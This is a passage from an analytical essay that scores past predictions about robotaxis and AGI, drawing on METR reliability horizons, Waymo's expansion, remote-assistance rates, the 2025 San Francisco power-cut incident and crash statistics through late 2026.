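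Patel put several of the optimists' arguments to Karpathy, who agreed that the need for fast reactions limits the size of a car's model, and that things made of bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. A company can serve another copy of a model cheaply, but it needs another car to add a taxi. Karpathy was less convinced that large models now come with perception and common sense, which would make moving AI into a new job no harder than moving a robotaxi into a new city. He said the models still had many gaps. He guessed that AGI was about a decade away, far sooner than Brooks expected. In 2024 he had also used self-driving to illustrate how automation arrives gradually, so he treated its history more as a guide to pace than as a reason to expect failure.

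### How fast the nines arrive

Christiano and Karpathy could both be right if reliability improves much faster in some kinds of work than in others. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, offers some evidence that it does. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In software, science questions and math contests, horizons were at least 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that a person must supervise, the horizon doubled about every 20 months.

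METR got the Tesla figure from a website that collects owners' reports of disengagements, the moments when the system stops driving or the person takes over. It converted the distance between disengagements into driving time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. Owners may use the system mostly where they expect it to work, which would make it look more reliable than it is. The bigger problem is that METR had no usable figures from Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead of Tesla. Driving was also the only real-world activity in the comparison. The rest were standardized tests, which are easy to run and score and therefore easy to train for, so some of the difference in pace may come from comparing tests with a real-world activity.

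METR's method also gives a way to check the march of nines. With the average slope it found for software tasks, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a 100-minute horizon, this implies the following:

| Success rate required | Longest task at that rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 minutes |
| 90% | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds |

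Each nine after the first costs about four doublings of the horizon. So Karpathy's rule holds on this curve, and the gap that Christiano conceded is enormous. But if the horizon doubles every four months, another nine takes only about 16 months. For Tesla, one more nine on a trip of fixed length means going ten times as far between disengagements. At a doubling every 20 months, that takes five and a half years. (Karpathy remembered a faster pace, about one nine every two years.)

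Nobody has measured the bottom rows of that table. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%. A test can also easily leave out the kind of task the model would fail in real use, which is Marcus's complaint about edge cases.

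The harm a mistake can do also affects how fast a system can learn. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In both cases, a better system produces better data, which improves the system. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for cars, because safety limits how much further each new version can drive than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a weaker form of this "capability-reliability gap" in jobs such as booking travel or customer service, where mistakes do less harm than a crash but still too much to let an AI agent learn freely by making them.

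Their argument is about how quickly people can put AI to use, and they say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. This makes driving a better guide to when AI will run hospitals than to when it will match a doctor on written exams. An optimist about AGI could accept the whole argument without changing their forecast for when AGI will arrive.

### Brooks's inference in 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several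 checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow.

Robotaxis still operated only within mapped areas, even as those areas grew. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities where the public could use Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that the company was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas in late October. That addition is five times the size of the 2020 Phoenix service.

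AI still couldn't drive everywhere an ordinary teenager can when it proved a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for 167 years. This refutes the idea that driving is easier than hard intellectual work and that AI should therefore master it first. Bouchard's question depended on that idea, which Christiano and Kokotajlo had both doubted in 2023, when doubting it was much less popular.

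The comparison is a little unfair to cars, because one success is enough in mathematics. A model can fail a thousand times without hurting anyone, and the checking program rejects the failures. By that standard, cars had succeeded by 1987, when the engineer Ernst Dickmanns first announced, at a conference Brooks attended, that a car had driven itself on the autobahn at 90 kilometers an hour. But that car was a much worse driver than most adults, while the 2026 proof was beyond any mathematician. The proof shows what AI can do when mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect, but it is weak evidence about whether AI can do a job that requires getting things right almost every time.

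Brooks's argument still holds in its narrow form, that an AGI must be able to drive anywhere a person can. AI can become good at mathematics first without contradicting this, because mathematical ability alone would not make it an AGI. By that definition, AGI had not arrived by December 2026.

His description of driving as "a very low bound" is harder to assess. He can defend it by pointing to physical tasks that are harder than driving. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) notes that no laboratory had yet shown a home robot that could get around a cluttered house with even a single step in it. But Brooks also repeats a comment from his original forecasts: "What is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots." If that is right, the fact that more people can drive than can do mathematics is no reason to expect AI to master driving first.

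Kokotajlo's race was also still undecided. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September. Adding Waymo's other states would still leave the total far below a million. No program beat the best people at every remote job either. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still described AI abilities as "jagged" and warned that even a model with an eight-hour horizon could not automate all jobs.

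Brooks also argued in 2019 that if AGI was a long way off, nobody could yet say anything sensible about what it promised or threatened. That follows only if AI has to become AGI in his sense before it matters much. A system that can settle the Riemann hypothesis but cannot drive is not AGI by his definition, but it could still have large effects on science, work and security. His argument about cars doesn't show when those effects would arrive.

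## What robotaxis have done since 2020, and whose forecasts held up

When Waymo opened its Phoenix service, it reportedly aimed for about a hundred driverless rides a week. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to Hubbard's analysis of the state regulator's figures. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 US cities with a Waymo service at the end of October, and 15 more the company listed as "up next". Waymo's fleet had grown from about 300 vans in 2020 to nearly 4,000 cars, judging by the size of a recall described in KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

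Phoenix had more than 500 of those cars and a service area of over 340 square miles, according to Bloomberg estimates reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). The service area was about seven times as large as in 2020, but little more than half of the 600 square miles the press had expected in 2017.

Waymo's growth has slowed. Its rides more than tripled in 2025, to 15 million, but its California rides in September 2026 were up 50% from a year earlier and only about 8% above their April peak. Its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in the state that summer. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, though the division's other businesses account for some of that loss.

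Weather also still limits the service. In 2020 the vans did not run driverless in heavy rain or dust storms. By October 2025 the cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), but the company was still working on snow. Waymo has since started giving rides in Denver, where it snows every winter.

### How often the cars need help

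The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every car, and that these workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. This supported Brooks's suspicion that people were doing much of the work. A company that has more helpers than cars also saves nothing by removing the drivers.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that robotaxis were still believed to need help every few miles. Waymo's rate appears to be much lower, based on the California figures. From July to September its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state and made 161,824 stops during which remote staff helped them. That is one stop every 206 miles, at least 40 times the distance Cruise's cars went between interventions. The comparison may overstate Waymo's advantage, because a count of stops could miss questions that staff answered while a car kept moving. Waymo's rate was no better than in the previous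 quarter.

Those 33.3 million miles come to about 2.5 million a week, which happens to match the invented example of a service giving 500,000 rides a week. That example assumed one puzzling event every 1,000 miles. The real rate of stops was nearly five times as high, which works out to about 73 an hour across California. If each took five minutes to resolve, an average of six people would be busy at any moment, for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars. Waymo would need more staff than that to cover busy periods, but far fewer than the one per car that Brooks had thought possible in 2021.

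An adviser also has a different job from a remote driver. A remote driver must see the road with almost no delay and steer continuously, so a lost connection leaves nobody in control. An adviser answers a question, such as whether a lane is open, while the software goes on steering and braking. If the answer is slow, the car usually stays stopped in the road. Zipper (2026) writes in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that remote staff occasionally take the controls, which contradicts Waymo's account.

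Unlike a safety driver, an adviser who waits for the software to call can't catch a mistake that the software fails to detect. In November 2025 an empty Waymo came down the steep street outside Brooks's house toward a delivery truck with a long load hanging off the back. By his account, it tried three times to squeeze past, and each time he walked toward it until it stopped. It eventually turned around, and he inferred that it had called for help by then.

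In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks adds two other groups of helpers, the agents passengers can call from the car and the gig workers who do jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Both groups add to the cost of a ride, since a taxi driver does these things as part of the job, but they have little to do with whether software can drive.

### A power cut and some traffic cones

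On 20 December 2025 large parts of San Francisco lost power. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this first, a sensible precaution at a single intersection. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

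The long tail does not easily explain this, because Waymo had told Phoenix New Times in 2018 that a van might call for help in exactly this situation. The company had a procedure for one dark intersection but had not planned for so many cars using it at once. An average of 73 stops an hour is a poor guide to staffing, because a power cut or an earthquake can make a whole fleet request help together. Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks. Brooks saw this as removing a safety feature because the company had too few people to support it.

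In May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway driving after several of its cars entered sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). One passenger wrote that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops", in a post that Barmann (2026) reproduced in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. Waymo updated the software to recognize these closures better and plan routes differently. At the end of July, the cars began returning to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

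Roadworks are an ordinary part of driving, and Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the cases where a self-driving car crashes or gives up control involve situations that are routine for people. This fits Marcus's claim that the software lacks a kind of understanding that people have, and fits less well with the idea that the cars only need to encounter more unusual situations. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported that Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026. In the earlier invented example, a fleet that had driven that far would have met about 95% of even the situations that occur once in a hundred million miles.

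On the other hand, Waymo had offered freeway rides to customers only since late 2025, so it had much less experience there than on city streets. It also returned its cars to freeways in about ten weeks, which is quick if the fix holds.

Waymo itself does not expect better AI to make self-driving easy. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of its onboard software, made this case in August 2026 in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Waymo had gradually replaced many specialized models with fewer, larger ones, but when it tried end-to-end systems, it found that these alone could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Thirumalai said a car cannot "hit refresh" when a model hallucinates, which even the best large models sometimes do.

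Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, since a shortcut would help rivals such as Tesla catch up. Still, the claim is evidence against the optimists who expected end-to-end training alone to bring cars to human level. If Thirumalai is right, the skeptics also have less reason to use robotaxis as a gauge of AI, because a big advance could take years to increase the number of rides.

### Deaths and injuries

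Traffic deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to show whether it causes fewer of them than human drivers do. The rule of three gives a rough estimate of the distance needed. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/*n* per mile, because a fleet with that rate would average three deaths over *n* miles and have only about a 5% chance of none. In 2016, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe.

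Waymo's October 2020 safety paper included 65,000 driverless miles, enough to rule out only a death rate more than 4,000 times the human one. The company's August 2026 statement drew on its first 200 million driverless miles, about 3,000 times as many. Ruling out a death rate higher than the human one would take about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo had reached 300 million by that October, which would have been enough if nobody had died.

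But according to Zipper, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. The rule of three applies only when there have been no deaths. With two deaths, the upper bound rises to about 6.3/*n*, so Waymo would need to drive roughly 580 million miles to bring the bound down to the human rate, and more if anyone else has died since.

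Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used the two crashes to argue that Waymo's record was nothing to celebrate. Two deaths in 127 million miles is one per 64 million, compared with about one per 80 million for American drivers. However, with only two deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, a range that includes rates far better and far worse than the human one.

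The comparison also puts Waymo at a disadvantage because one of the crashes involved seven vehicles. The national rate counts a death like that against the miles driven by all vehicles, while Raifman's calculation counts it against Waymo's miles alone. Raifman and Trent Victor, Waymo's head of safety research, both agreed that the company had not driven far enough for clear conclusions. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks clear conclusions would take about 2 billion miles.

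Injuries are more common, so they give an answer sooner. Victor told Zipper that Waymo had cut crashes with serious injuries or deaths more than tenfold compared with human drivers. Waymo employees have co-authored dozens of peer-reviewed papers on the subject. Several researchers were still unconvinced:

- Liu said that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, and that he had seen no unbiased analysis based on raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes data on its crashes and where they happen.
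- Koopman pointed out that a robotaxi carries nobody half the time and one person the other half, while an ordinary taxi carries one or two. It has a third as many people inside to hurt, so he would expect a third as much harm to them even if it drove no better.
- He also argued that a major software update makes the old record a poor guide to the new system. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses.

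Koopman's point about empty seats does not apply to pedestrians and cyclists, and on its own it would explain a threefold reduction, not a tenfold one. In California, where the figures include every contact however minor, Waymo's collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, although its cars drove 18% further. The cars and their helpers together probably injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets, but it is still unknown whether they kill fewer.

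### The forecasts

Several of the verdicts depend on whether a car that can ask for remote help counts as driverless.

| Forecast | If remote help is allowed | If remote help disqualifies a service |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks: no driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2022 | Wrong, if Phoenix's suburbs count | Right |
| Brooks: not in 10 major cities before 2025 | Right | Right |
| Brooks: not in 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028 | Very probably right | Very probably right |
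| Brooks: no service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032 | Wrong, or nearly so | Right so far |
| Christiano: even odds of 10 large cities by about January 2026 | Too early by some months | Too early, by an unknown amount |
| Kokotajlo: a million rides a day in 2025 | Wrong | Wrong |

The first row uses the year from Brooks's original 2018 list, which his January 2021 scorecard repeats. His 2026 tables give 2021 instead. This is probably a copying error, since he says he never changes the dates, and it makes no difference here because Waymo opened to the public in October 2020. Brooks could argue that Chandler, Mesa and Tempe do not count as a major city.

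Brooks had a better defense in the 2018 post itself, where he wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" and not demonstrations. A service giving a hundred rides a week was clearly not a viable sustainable business. Waymo's service may still not be one, so his 2032 forecast could be defended in the same way.

He came closest to conceding his forecast for 2032. On 1 January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He held back because people were still helping the cars and the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where to drop him off. In mid-2026 he decided to allow remote help, but only in judging his 50-city forecast, which he expected to win either way. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 forecast, the complaint about drop-off points would be his only remaining reason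 not to concede that he had missed by eight years.

His reasoning about the 50 cities was weaker than his conclusion. He assumed Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo had already tripled to 15 by October, and tripling again would take it to 45. But the 15 cities on its "up next" list would bring the total to only 30, so he will probably be right.

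After losing his 2016 bets, Christiano made a new forecast in July 2023. His median was two and a half years, or about January 2026, until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo was in only five or six that January. It had reached 11 by the end of August, by Compton's count, but Orlando is too small to qualify and some of the others were open only to people on a waiting list. Waymo opened to everyone in Dallas in August, according to its *From the road* (2026), and in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. Christiano was therefore too optimistic by between a few months and most of a year, which is a good result for a forecast he admitted was based only on public announcements. His median for a stricter version, in which the service had to cover more than half of a city's commutes, was three and a half years, or about January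 2027.

Kokotajlo's forecast of a million rides a day in 2025 did much worse. Waymo averaged about 41,000 a day that year. If its cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, it was giving about 90,000 a day by September 2026. Waymo would need another six years to reach a million at California's growth rate of 50% a year, or about two years if its rides tripled annually again. Kokotajlo had dropped the forecast long before it failed. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis by 2020 was further off than any of these, since Waymo had about 4,000 six years later.

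Marcus has put fewer dates on his claims about cars. In 2016 he thought the problem might take ten years to solve, or perhaps fifty. Ten years later, no car can drive everywhere a person can. His proposed bet with Musk, on whether AI can do three of five tasks, runs until 2029. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof suggests that AI can already do one of the five tasks, putting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus would then win only if AI failed at three of the other four. None of the five involves driving, so robotaxis cannot settle the bet.
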